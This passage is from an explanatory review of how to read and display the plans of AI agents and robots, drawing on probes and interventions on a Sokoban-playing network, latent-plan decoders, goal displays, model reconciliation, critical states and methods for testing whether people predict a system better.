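Plain accuracy would be a poor measure here because the agent never touches most squares. If the correct answer is "never" for 54 of 64 squares, a probe that always predicts "never" is right 84% of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which is the average of the F1 scores for the five answers. The F1 score for an answer combines how often the probe is right when it predicts that answer with the share of true cases it finds. A probe that always predicts "never" would have a macro F1 score of about 0.18.

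As a control, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board instead of the network's activations. It did far worse, so the network must have computed something that the probe could not compute from the board alone. Giving the probes a three-by-three patch of squares as input helped the control considerably but barely helped the probes trained on activations. This suggests that the network stores its prediction for a square in the activations at that square.

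Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC and tested similar probes on hard levels. The box probe reached an F1 of 86.4% and the agent probe 72.3%. The box probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

### From separate readings to a picture of the plan

A designer can turn these readings into a display by drawing an arrow on every square where the probe's output isn't "never". The arrows usually join up into routes from boxes to targets. Each small probe reads one square and has no access to the outputs for other squares, so it can't be what joins the arrows into routes. More powerful decoders lack this safeguard. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a decoder that reads a whole navigation plan from a language model's activations at once. A decoder that worked step by step could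 use its own earlier outputs to fill in a plausible route, even if the activations only weakly specified one.

The Sokoban arrows contain mistakes, such as a gap in an otherwise complete route. The box routes contain fewer mistakes than the agent's walking route, and nearly all of the mistakes disappear later in the level.

The arrows also change in ways that make sense in the game. In one level, they first show a box going down a short corridor. That plan would fail because the box would block the corridor and the agent couldn't get round it to push it further. A few ticks later, the arrows show a longer route that avoids the corridor. In another level, they first lead two boxes to the same target, then lead one of them to a different target. When the experimenters added a wall in the middle of a level, the arrows went round it. The network also produced routes on boards with no agent, though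 some of these later vanished.

Bush and colleagues give five examples of each kind of change, on levels they built by hand so that the plans would be easy to see. The examples show that the plan gets revised, but not how often. The nearest measurement is of how quickly the plan improves. Taufeeque and colleagues found that in an ordinary step the box probe's F1 rises by 0.60 percentage points and the plan grows by 1.37 squares.

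The plan improves faster while the agent is pacing, which means walking in a loop without touching a box. Most pacing happens in the first five steps of a level. The probe's F1 is 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at matching moments elsewhere, and then rises by 0.96 points per step. Making the agent stand still for the first six steps of a level removed about 75% of the early loops, so most of them seem to give the agent extra computing time.

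A person watching the screen would see an agent wandering and arrows that are often wrong. The designer could hide the arrows for the first few steps or mark them as provisional. A message such as "still planning" would be harder to derive from the network, because a probe for whether the agent was pacing reached an F1 of only 31%. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the network probably doesn't represent pacing.

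### Changing the activations to change the behaviour

Even accurate arrows could show a by-product of the network's computation rather than a plan it acts on. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that readable information about the future may reflect anticipation, or may be there because it helps with the current prediction. To test whether a network acts on a plan, researchers edit the activations and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

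Bush and colleagues made the edit by adding the probe's weights to the activations at a square. In the invented example, adding the weights for "never" changes the activations from (2, −1, 1) to (1, −3, 1). The score for "never" rises from 0 to 5 and the score for "right" falls from 3 to 2, so the probe now outputs "never".

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then edited the network's internal representation to mark squares on the short route "never" and put an arrow at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Edits to the network's last layer succeeded 98.8% of the time for walking and 80.6% for boxes.

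Random weights of similar size worked 27.8% of the time for walking and 4.1% for boxes. The walking figure had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points across random probes. Perhaps any disturbance on the short route sometimes diverts the agent. Without this comparison, a success rate of 30% might have looked like evidence of a plan. The box edits were also less convincing in the first layer, where they succeeded 56.2% of the time and random ones 31.5%.

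Taufeeque and colleagues set a harder test. They used standard difficult levels and tried to change any step of a plan, with 24,000 cases for the average figures. Their edit is the smallest one that lifts the score for the chosen answer to a set value α:

new activations = old activations + (weights ÷ squared length of weights) × max(0, α − current score)

They also set the scores of the other directions to zero. In the "best case" column below, an edit counts as successful if the agent followed at least one of the alternative directions that would not obviously get a box stuck.

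| What the probe reads | F1 | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent's steps | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The table shows that a probe can be accurate without providing a way to change what the agent does. The probe for the next box is slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's steps, yet editing along it almost never changes which box the agent pushes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. Probes could partly predict which animal a model would name in its next sentence, with an F1 near 0.6 for two of the models, but the features they found seemed to have no causal effect on the word.

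A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the network may use the property but store it somewhere the edit missed. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square where the box or agent stood, so the neighbouring squares still held the old plan. When they stopped editing, the network usually went back to a better plan.

### Is it searching?

Both groups conclude that the DRC has a plan and acts on it, but they disagree about how it forms the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. A network could form a plan without searching, for example by repeatedly revising a single draft.

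Bush and colleagues interpret the changing arrows as a search. Routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets until they meet, which resembles bidirectional search. Several routes grow at once. The network replaces routes that can't work, which looks like evaluation.

Taufeeque and colleagues also saw plans change, but they did not find the network holding several plans at once or a mechanism for choosing between them. They used another probe to look for the value of each plan. The probe could read the network's overall estimate of its prospects almost perfectly, probably by counting the squares the agent was going to step on, but they found no separate values for competing routes. The thinking time a level needed also had little relation to how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, did to solve it. They labelled their conclusion against search "low confidence" and accepted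 that most of the evidence fits either view. The two disagreeing papers share a co-author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso.

If the network revises a single draft plan, the display can show only the current arrows. But if it compares alternatives, the display could also show the route the network almost chose, which would warn the user that the plan may change.

### Path channels

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how the network builds its routes, which largely moved the argument in Bush and colleagues' favour. They looked directly at the network's 96 channels instead of using probes. Each channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer holds for every square, taken across the whole board. They classed 59 of the channels as path channels. When a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, the network is set to push a box right from there.

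Some path channels hold moves for the near future and others hold later ones. Suppose one box has to cross a square going right, and then another has to cross it going down. The network stores the "down" move in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term one once the first box has crossed. A display with one arrow per square for the next push would leave out the second box's move.

To check that the plan is in these path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels carried over from earlier steps. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 path channels picked at random.

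The network's weights start route fragments at boxes and targets, then extend them in both directions, straight or around corners, until they reach an obstacle. An obstacle produces negative activation, which spreads back along the fragment and can erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. In a level with two equally good routes, both were visible at the first tick, but one soon disappeared. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the connections between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

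So the network generates alternatives and selects among them. Unlike a textbook search, it never represents a complete future board, and it treats each box separately. The strength of a route doesn't record its length either. Short routes tend to win because they connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to get the agent to take the longer of two paths. They describe their account as partial, and 21 channels still have no label.

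Editing the channels also succeeded more often than editing along the earlier probes. The difference was small for box moves (86.3% against 82.5%) and larger for the agent's own steps (53.2% against 20.7%). Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely vary along with the plan. The probe for the agent's steps therefore made that part of the plan look less important than it is.

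### Drawing pictures from a latent plan

The DRC's memory happens to be laid out like the board. Many planners use codes with no such layout, so a designer may train a decoder to turn the codes into pictures. Latplan trained its decoder together with its codes, which favored codes that could be decoded into pictures. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) trained its decoders only after everything else.

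LePlanner uses a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change after an action. This network turns each camera image into 192 numbers. LePlanner drafts a plan of five blocks of five actions each, runs it through the world model, and revises it three times to bring the numbers for the predicted result closer to those for a goal picture. In its main setting, it carries out one block and then plans again from a new image.

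Bansal and colleagues trained separate decoders for two of their four tasks. In TwoRooms an agent has to go through a doorway, and in PushT it has to push a T-shaped block into position. The decoders do not affect which actions are chosen. The TwoRooms decoder's error was 324 times smaller than the error from always drawing the average image. The PushT decoder's error on new images was only 3.7 times smaller, and its pictures show where the block is but are too blurry for detail.

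To tell a bad decoder from a bad prediction, Bansal and colleagues compare three rows of pictures:

- what the camera actually saw
- the same image turned into a code and drawn again by the decoder
- the future that the world model predicted, drawn by the decoder

Any difference between the top two rows is the decoder's error, and any further difference between the second and third is the world model's. In one TwoRooms example, the top two rows match throughout. The predicted agent gets stuck at the dividing wall after the first block, while the real one goes through the doorway and just reaches the goal. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a smooth predictor crosses walls when it shouldn't, which is hard to reconcile with this example, where the predicted agent gets stuck at one.

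Someone who took those pictures as a forecast would have predicted a failure. The pictures accurately showed what the world model predicted, but LePlanner replaced the later blocks before carrying them out. A display for such a planner should show which part of the plan the planner is about to execute.

A decoder can also draw convincing details that the planner never used. Suppose the fridge robot's code records the position of the arm but not whether the door is open. If the door was closed in nearly all the training images, the decoder will draw it closed, because it has to fill in that part of the image and a closed door is usually correct. The three-row comparison would show the error once someone tried an image with the door open.

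It would not detect a planner that ignores information its code contains. Suppose the code records the door and the decoder draws it perfectly, but the robot goes to the door whether or not it is open. All three rows could match, and a viewer would reasonably assume that the door in the picture affected the decision. To find out whether it did, a tester has to edit the code so that the door changes and see whether the plan changes too. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires such an edit to produce the intended sequence of predictions, not just alter the next reading. It also compares the edit with no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at something else.

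### The warning from saliency maps

Researchers have skipped these tests when interpreting saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over an image to show which regions affect a network's output. One way to make a saliency map is to blur each region in turn and measure how much the output changes. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents based on such maps, and only three of those claims came with further experimental evidence.

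Atrey and colleagues then tested some typical claims by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and people often say that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim for it. The saliency map is bright around the tunnel, but when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, tunnel included, the bright region did not reliably move with it. An agent that aimed at tunnels should have treated the moved one in much the same way.

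In saliency maps for Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the score was often as bright as the player. Atrey and colleagues reset the score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's performance by different amounts, but the score's brightness followed much the same pattern as before. They also found no consistent link between an enemy's brightness and its distance from the player, although enemies had seemed to light up when close. Moving the enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on their brightness.

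Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by experiment. A user study can't replace that experiment, because it measures what viewers do with a map, not whether the map is right.

### A procedure for a new network

Probing requires choosing what to look for, and a poor choice can undermine all the later analysis. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and Bush and colleagues' research question, but not their results. On average, the team recovered 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' 11 findings. It did better at probing than at interventions, and it missed the bidirectional planning. Simpler AI set-ups recovered 6.1% to 19.2%, partly because they settled early on unsuitable things to probe for.

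For the fridge robot, a designer who wants to display "Needs an empty gripper to open the door" could proceed as follows.

1. **Train the probe.** Record the activations over many tasks, label each moment "gripper empty" or "gripper full", and train a linear probe. Train another to read which action comes next. Keep some whole tasks aside for testing.
2. **Compare it with a control.** Train the same probes on the raw camera image and sensor readings. If they do just as well, the result says nothing about what the network has worked out.
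3. **Intervene.** While the gripper is empty and the door closed, edit the activations towards "gripper full". A network that uses this fact should stop heading straight for the door, but one that follows a habit will carry on. Repeat the test with no edit, with random edits of the same size and with edits towards an unrelated property. Restart the task each time, because a recurrent network may carry traces of the last edit.
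4. **Check predictions on new cases.** Set up situations that were missing from the training data, such as a fridge that is already open, and write down what the display predicts before the robot moves. Score the opening moments separately from the rest, since a plan that is still forming will be less accurate.

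## Deciding what to display, how much and when

Probes on the Sokoban network can supply an arrow for every square on the board, but a supervisor may only need to know which box the agent will push next. Everything on the screen takes some of the user's attention, so the designer has to start from what the user needs to predict.

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) sorts what a system can show into three levels: its current state, the reasoning behind its actions, and what it will do next. For example, a warning light shows an error state, a driving assistant might explain why it is helping more in bad weather, and a cleaning robot might project the path it is about to take.

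Each level involves further choices. The fridge robot could show its goal, its next step, all three steps, or several possible goals with a probability for each, and it could do so in pictures, speech or text. If someone will supervise the robot for months, the designer could instead prepare a few examples of how it behaves in different situations.

### One goal or all the candidates

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, compared several displays of a robot's inferred goal while keeping its controller the same. Their 25 participants steered a robot arm with a joystick. The robot inferred from the joystick movements and a camera which object the person wanted, and added its own movement towards that object. The arm followed a blend of the two:

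(1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command

where α grows with the robot's confidence. Suppose the user pushes left (−1) towards a bottle, but the robot has inferred that the target is a cup on the right (+1), and α is 0.6. The blend is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, so the arm drifts right while the user pushes left. Without a display, the user has to work out from this drift that the robot has the wrong goal.

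Belsare and colleagues tested four displays:

- **Sparse visual:** a box on a tablet's video picture around the most likely object
- **Rich visual:** boxes around all the candidates, with names, confidence scores and colours from red to green
- **Sparse spoken:** the name of the most likely object, whenever the robot's inference changed
- **Rich spoken:** the name and confidence score of every candidate above 40%

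Participants also worked with the robot's assistance but no display, and with the joystick alone. In one task they put drinks and mustard bottles on a two-level shelf. In the other they sorted three pieces of recycling, in a set order, from a cluttered table of six objects.

In both tasks, all four displays significantly increased the share of time that the robot's inferred goal matched the user's, compared with assistance alone. They also reduced how often the robot changed its inference. Because the controller was the same, the improvement must have come from how people steered. The four displays did not differ significantly on either measure, so showing the full distribution over goals had no detectable benefit over showing only the most likely goal. With 25 participants, the study could have missed a small benefit.

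Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale. In the cluttered sorting task, the average rose from 4.56 with no display to 5.52 with the sparse visual one (p = 0.033 after correction for multiple comparisons). None of the other displays raised trust significantly in that task, and none of the four did in the shelving task. But average trust in the shelving task rose by almost as much with the sparse visual display, from 4.40 to 5.28, so the study is weak evidence that the display's effect on trust depends on clutter.

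Preferences varied more clearly between the tasks:

| Preferred interface | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 4% | 8% |
| Assistance, no display | 8% | 4% |
| Sparse spoken | 12% | 16% |
| Rich spoken | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse visual | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | 52% | 16% |

Thirteen people preferred the rich visual display for shelving, but only four preferred it for sorting. One participant liked the confidence scores while shelving but said of sorting, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." People can ignore numbers on a screen more easily than a voice in their headphones, which may be why rich speech did badly. A few participants preferred sparse speech because it let them keep their eyes on the objects.

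The participants already knew the goal, so the study tested whether they could get the robot to infer it, not whether they could predict the robot's next movement.

### Which step to mention first

In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, Persiani and Hellström found that describing a robot's plan from the first step to the last was the slowest way to convey its goal. Their method starts with the steps that best separate the robot's plan from the others the listener considers possible. For example, if all four plausible plans go through the central corridor but only the robot's actual plan includes picking up a red circle, the robot mentions the circle first because that rules out the other three.

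Ten people read descriptions of a warehouse robot's plans, one step at a time, and chose its goal from three options. When they read the steps in an order chosen to be informative, 85% of their answers were correct after about two steps, or a fifth of the plan. They needed about half the plan to reach that accuracy when they read the steps in reverse order, and nearly all of it when they read them in plan order.

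This order suits someone who wants to know the robot's goal, but it can hide the next movement. A person standing in front of the fridge, for example, needs to hear the robot say "I will open the door" before "I will put the mug in the fridge."

### Model reconciliation

A user who knows the goal can still expect the wrong plan if they are mistaken about the robot. Model reconciliation, introduced in the first section, is a way to choose which mistakes to correct. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as complete if, once the user accepts it, no other plan looks better than the planner's. The minimal explanation is the complete one with the fewest facts.

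In the fridge example, suppose each action costs 1, and going to the door before fetching the mug adds 0.85 for the extra trip. The user believes that the robot has two arms, can lift five kilograms and runs for eight hours on a charge, but it has one arm, can lift two kilograms and runs for six hours. A program can try each correction in turn and recalculate the cost of both plans in the user's model.

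| Fact displayed | Cost of mug first | Cost of door first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3.85 |
| "The robot can lift two kilograms" | 3 | 3.85 |
| "The robot runs for six hours" | 3 | 3.85 |
| "The robot has one arm" | 5 | 3.85 |

With one arm, the robot would have to take the five-action detour from the first section if it picked up the mug first, so opening the door first is optimal. The display can therefore show "the robot has one arm" and leave out the other two facts. A simpler method, which lists every difference that concerns an action in the plan, would also have included the lifting limit.

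The effect on predictability can be calculated with the noisy-efficiency formula from the first section. For an observer who considers only these two plans, the correction raises the probability of door first from 0.30 to 0.76 when β is 1, and from 0.07 to 0.97 when β is 3. The increase is larger when β is 3 because the observer expects a more efficient robot.

These figures assume that the user works out what follows from having one arm. Chakraborti and colleagues likewise assume that the user can plan as well as the robot. The participants in the PerceptTwin study may not have made that inference, so it would be safer to display the consequence too: "One arm, so it opens the door before picking up the mug."

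The user also has to believe the explanation. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) compared a robot that told its human partner what to do with one that explained its own actions. The commands worked better, and many participants doubted that the robot's explanations were true.

A minimal explanation can also stop working when the user learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of the Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who knows none of this sees no reason for the tucking, and "driving requires a tucked arm" is enough to justify it. If the user later learns that driving requires a lowered torso too, the plan looks wrong again because it seems to leave out lowering the torso. If the explanation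 instead says that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it, no later correction can make the plan look wrong.

How much shorter a minimal explanation is than a full list of differences depends on the task. In block-stacking problems where the two models differed in ten ways, two or three facts were enough. In a delivery problem with five differences, four or all five were needed. Finding a minimal explanation can also be slow. In a timing test on four block-stacking problems with ten differences, it took between 48 seconds and nearly two hours.

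Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested such explanations on 27 people in the user study *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Each person saw a rescue robot's route on a map that might be out of date, and had to say whether the route was the best one or only a workable one. They could spend points on an explanation, which came as corrections to the map. People who bought explanations mostly judged the route correctly. Everyone could ask for an explanation, so it is unclear how well people would have done without one. The study also didn't test whether explanations help people predict a route, because participants saw the route before judging it.

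The study also compared explaining a plan with changing it to suit the user. On average, the robot's lowest-cost routes had a plan cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to the user's map. Routes that already looked best on the user's map needed no corrections but had a plan cost of 16. A compromise had a plan cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. People asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route already looked best on their map.

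Several minimal explanations may be equally short, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some more than others. Letting the user ask a question avoids some of the guesswork about which one to show. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns a user's question into an extra constraint on the planner. If the user asked "Why not pick up the mug first?", the fridge robot's planner would have to start with that step, and the display could show the resulting five-step plan beside the original three-step one. The question also shows what the user expected, but the user has to notice the surprising step and have time to ask.

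### Before, during or after

A display shown before execution lets the user stop the plan, but it may need to include more explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues asked people to write explanations for a teammate and noticed that an explanation given after execution can be shorter. A commander who has watched the robot drive down a corridor marked as blocked can work out that the rubble has gone, but a display shown before the robot sets off has to include that information.

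During execution, the display competes for the user's attention with whatever else they are doing. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), 12 people rated a robot's explanations of its own navigation. Their average trust score was 3.81 when the robot gave explanations with context at a moderate frequency and 3.49 when it gave explanations very often, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.063).

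A designer can tie messages to events instead of choosing a fixed frequency. The sparse spoken display in Belsare and colleagues' study announced only changes in the inferred goal, and the household robot similarly explains itself before unexpected actions. Even brief announcements can become a nuisance, though, if a robot keeps changing its inferred goal.

### Critical states

A person deciding whether to let a car drive itself tomorrow needs to know the car's policy, the rule that determines its action in every situation. Displaying one plan helps little, because nobody can foresee the traffic. But there are far too many situations to show them all.

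Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose showing those where the choice of action matters most. While learning to drive, the car also learns to estimate a long-run score for each action in each situation. A state is critical if

score of the best action − average score of all actions > threshold

Suppose a car can steer left, go straight or steer right. Close behind a slow lorry, the scores might be 9, 1 and 2. Their average is 4, so the gap between the best score and the average is 5. On an empty road, the scores might be 9, 9 and 8.4, which gives an average of 8.8 and a gap of 0.2. With a threshold of 3, the display shows only the first state.

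Another rule selects states in which the policy nearly always takes the same action. This works only if training has encouraged the policy to vary its actions where the choice makes little difference. Otherwise the policy may rarely vary its action in any state, and every state will look critical. Huang and colleagues trained their policies this way but still found the score-based rule more reliable.

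Critical states can be nearly identical, so Huang and colleagues took the most critical tenth of 10,000 recorded states, sorted them into ten groups, and showed the most critical state from each. They tested this with 60 people and two driving policies. The policies crashed about equally often, but the less-trained one failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Each person saw either the critical states, randomly chosen states, or a one-minute recording of each policy, then rated how likely they would be to take control in further situations.

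People who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference between the policies. People in the critical-states group also rated the better policy as more trustworthy, but not significantly so.

The method's weakness is that it relies on the policy's own scores. If a car has not learned that stopping at a red light matters, no red light will appear among its critical states, and the user has to notice the omission. In an earlier experiment with the video game Pong, Huang and colleagues showed 72 people sets of states assembled by hand. A wrong action sharply lowered participants' trust, but a missing critical state made no significant difference. A designer could reduce this risk by adding situations that experienced drivers consider critical, whatever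 scores the policy gives them.

Short clips may also be easier to follow than single moments. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes HIGHLIGHTS, a program that finds important states and builds a sequence around each one to give the viewer context.

### Examples that teach the objective

A user can also learn what the planner is trying to achieve and work out its behaviour from that. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, used a simulated car whose objective was a weighted sum of features such as its distance from another car, acceleration and turning. Their program chooses the driving situations that maximise

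P(true objective | the car's behaviour in those situations)

It adds up to ten examples, one at a time, and each time picks the one that raises this probability most.

Suppose a viewer thinks the car is equally likely to be cautious, moderate or assertive. On an empty road all three would drive alike, so the viewer learns nothing. If the car merges ahead of another into a medium-sized gap, the viewer can rule out "cautious", and the other two rise to a probability of one half each. If it then brakes and merges behind when the gap is small, the viewer can also rule out "assertive", which leaves "moderate".

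Which examples the program selects depends on how it models the viewer. A viewer with perfect perception and reasoning could rule out every wrong objective after a single example, because each one would have produced a slightly different path, but real people can't see such small differences. In the version that worked best, the program assumed that viewers rule out an objective only if its path would have been clearly different from the one they saw.

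To measure prediction, Huang and colleagues showed people six new situations and asked them to pick the car's path from four options. People scored significantly better after seeing examples chosen with the best model of the viewer than examples chosen with the perfect-viewer model (p = 0.025), but not significantly better than after seeing random examples (p = 0.23). The number of examples was almost uncorrelated with scores (r = 0.03).

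The mix of examples mattered more. People who had seen the car merge only in front tended to assume that it always would, and they predicted merging behind less accurately than people who had seen no merging at all. When the program also had to include an example of each driving strategy, people did better than with random examples (p = 0.049, not corrected for multiple comparisons).

In the journal version, *Enabling robots to communicate their objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2019) conclude that none of the original models fully captures how people generalise from examples. One reason may be that people generalise in more than one way. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) considered that people may either infer the objective and reason from it, or copy the agent's action in the most similar example. In a study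 with 147 people, they found that the method people used varied with the task, and that choosing examples to suit that method sometimes improved predictions. The designer therefore has to test the examples with people doing the actual task.

Teaching techniques from schools have not yet helped much. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, asked some people to explain their predictions of a robot's path, and others to correct a wrong path and explain the mistake. Neither group predicted significantly better than people who simply practised, either immediately afterwards or about a day later. The study had only 39 participants, 30 of whom returned for the second test.

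### Matching the display to the prediction

| What the user must predict | What to display | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot will go for the right object | The one goal it has inferred, preferably in a picture | Hides a close second candidate |
| What an unfamiliar robot will end up doing | The steps that set its plan apart, first | Hides the next movement |
| The next movement | The next step, early enough for the user to react | Hides the purpose |
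| The order of steps in a surprising plan | The fewest facts that make it the best plan in the user's model, and what follows from them | The user may disbelieve the facts |
| Whether the plan might change | The leading alternatives with their probabilities | Takes attention, especially when spoken |
| When to take control | Critical states, plus situations chosen by experts | Omits dangers that the policy's scores miss |
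| Behaviour in new situations | Examples that reveal the objective and cover every strategy | One-sided examples mislead |

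## Testing whether a display helps people predict

A designer testing a display has to measure how much more often people predict the system correctly with it than without it, because people can often predict a good deal unaided. In the bottle-opening study, Edmonds and colleagues asked people to choose the robot's next action from eight options. Random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time, but people who had seen only video were right 48% of the time. If the study had compared displays only with random guessing, a display that scored 48% would have looked useful even though people did just as well with video alone.

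### Setting up the test

The designer first writes down what users have to predict, because a person can know where a robot will end up without knowing its next move. *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024) describes a study that tested the two predictions separately. After teaching a robot to move around a grid, participants predicted its next action from five random positions and its final goal from another five, and rated their certainty each time. For the fridge robot, the question could be "What will it do next?", with the options "open the door", "pick up the mug", "put the mug in" and "nothing".

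The designer then randomly assigns people to a group with the display or a group without it. Both groups should watch the same runs for the same length of time, because watching a robot can itself make it easier to predict. *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a study of 50 people in which watching had this effect. If the display group also saw more of the robot, the designer could not tell whether the display or the extra watching had helped.

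Researchers can also test the same people before and after they see the display. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had people study 16 examples of a classifier's decisions and predict its output on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but seeing the examples and answering the questions a second time might also have helped. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) addresses this by combining a baseline round with a group that never receives explanations.

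After the learning phase, everyone predicts new runs with the display switched off, so that no one can succeed by remembering old runs or copying the answer from the display. Participants should have to answer every question, because if they could skip the hard ones, a display that helped in only a few cases would look better than it is.

The test also needs runs in which the system does something unexpected. Hase and Bansal chose cases so that the classifier was right half the time, so people could not do well just by working out the correct answer themselves. For the fridge robot, some runs could start with the door already open, to see whether people predict that the robot will go to the door anyway.

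Which display leads to better predictions can depend on how hard the questions are. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed 216 people demonstrations of simulated robots and asked them to predict the best route in new settings. They classed a question as hard if few of the objectives that a viewer might still attribute to the robot would produce the right route. People got 86% of the easy questions right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. Demonstrations chosen to contradict the viewer's expectations led to better scores than the standard ones on hard questions (44% against 37%) but worse on easy ones (83% against 90%). Overall, the two methods did not differ significantly. The mix of questions should therefore match the situations in which users will need to predict the planner's behavior.

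Small tests can easily fail to detect that a display helps. Hase and Bansal collected between about 180 and 320 responses for each explanation method on each type of data, and their 95% confidence intervals still extended roughly 9 to 13 percentage points on either side of the estimated change. A test of that size could miss a real improvement of five points. Recruiting more people usually helps more than asking each person more questions, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

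### When to leave the display on

Testing people with the display off shows what they have learned from it. If users will always have the display in front of them, the designer also needs to test how well they predict while looking at it. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants had trouble remembering what they had learned when they had to predict, which would matter less to a driver who can glance at a screen.

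Leaving the display on while people make predictions may give away the answer. If the screen reads "Next: open the door", a correct prediction shows only that the person can read it. That is worth knowing if people have to read the screen at a glance or hear a message in a noisy room, but it is little evidence of whether they understand the robot.

To test understanding, the designer can change the situation and leave the original display on. In Hase and Bansal's test, people saw an input, the classifier's output and an explanation, then predicted the output for an edited input. The edit changed the output half the time, so always answering "same as before" would score about 50%. In the fridge case, the designer could show people a closed fridge with the line "Needs an empty gripper to open the door", then a picture of the same kitchen with the fridge open, and ask what the robot would do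 first.

The same leak can affect automated tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses trained models as stand-ins for people, and compares how well they predict another model's output with and without explanations. This makes it practical to screen many displays before recruiting anyone. But the stand-ins also receive explanations for the test cases, so they could do well by picking up clues to the answer that wouldn't help a person predict other cases.

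### Scoring the predictions

Plain accuracy can be misleading when one action is very common, as with the Sokoban probes. Suppose the test stops the fridge robot at 100 moments, and its next action is to drive at 70 of them. The table gives invented results for two participants.

| Robot's next action | Moments | Correct if always answering "drive" | Correct for someone who follows the task |
|---|---|---|---|
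| Drive | 70 | 70 | 49 |
| Open the door | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Pick up the mug | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| **Plain accuracy** | | 70% | 70% |
| **Average of the four actions' accuracies** | | 25% | 70% |

The two have the same overall accuracy, but only one can predict when the door will open. The designer should also report the average of the accuracies for each action, or choose test moments so that each action comes up equally often.

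When there are many possible actions, a test may also fail to show much difference between groups, because nearly everyone is wrong or nearly everyone is right. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, asked 86 people to predict the moves of a program playing a four-in-a-row game on a board of 36 squares. (The paper also gives the number of actions as 144, but that figure multiplies the squares by the length of a winning line.) On the four test moves, 10, 3, 3 and 80 people named the right square.

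Koujalgi and colleagues therefore give partial credit, based on the score that the program assigned to each square:

loss in value = score of the program's move − score of the predicted move

They also calculate loss in rank, which is how many places the predicted move falls below the program's choice. On the first test move, the best two squares scored 0.2118 and 0.2009. On the second, they scored 0.2438 and 0.2011. Predicting the second-best square gives a loss in rank of one on both moves, but the loss in value is about 0.011 on the first, where the decision was closer, and 0.043 on the second.

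So far, partial credit has made little difference. In the board-game study, right-or-wrong scoring found no significant differences between the eight groups. Scoring by loss in rank found one, on the first move (p = 0.042), where people who had two particular explanations made worse predictions. That could be chance, since four moves were tested. Koujalgi and colleagues also rescored an earlier study of 124 people, in which there were only four possible actions, and again found no significant differences.

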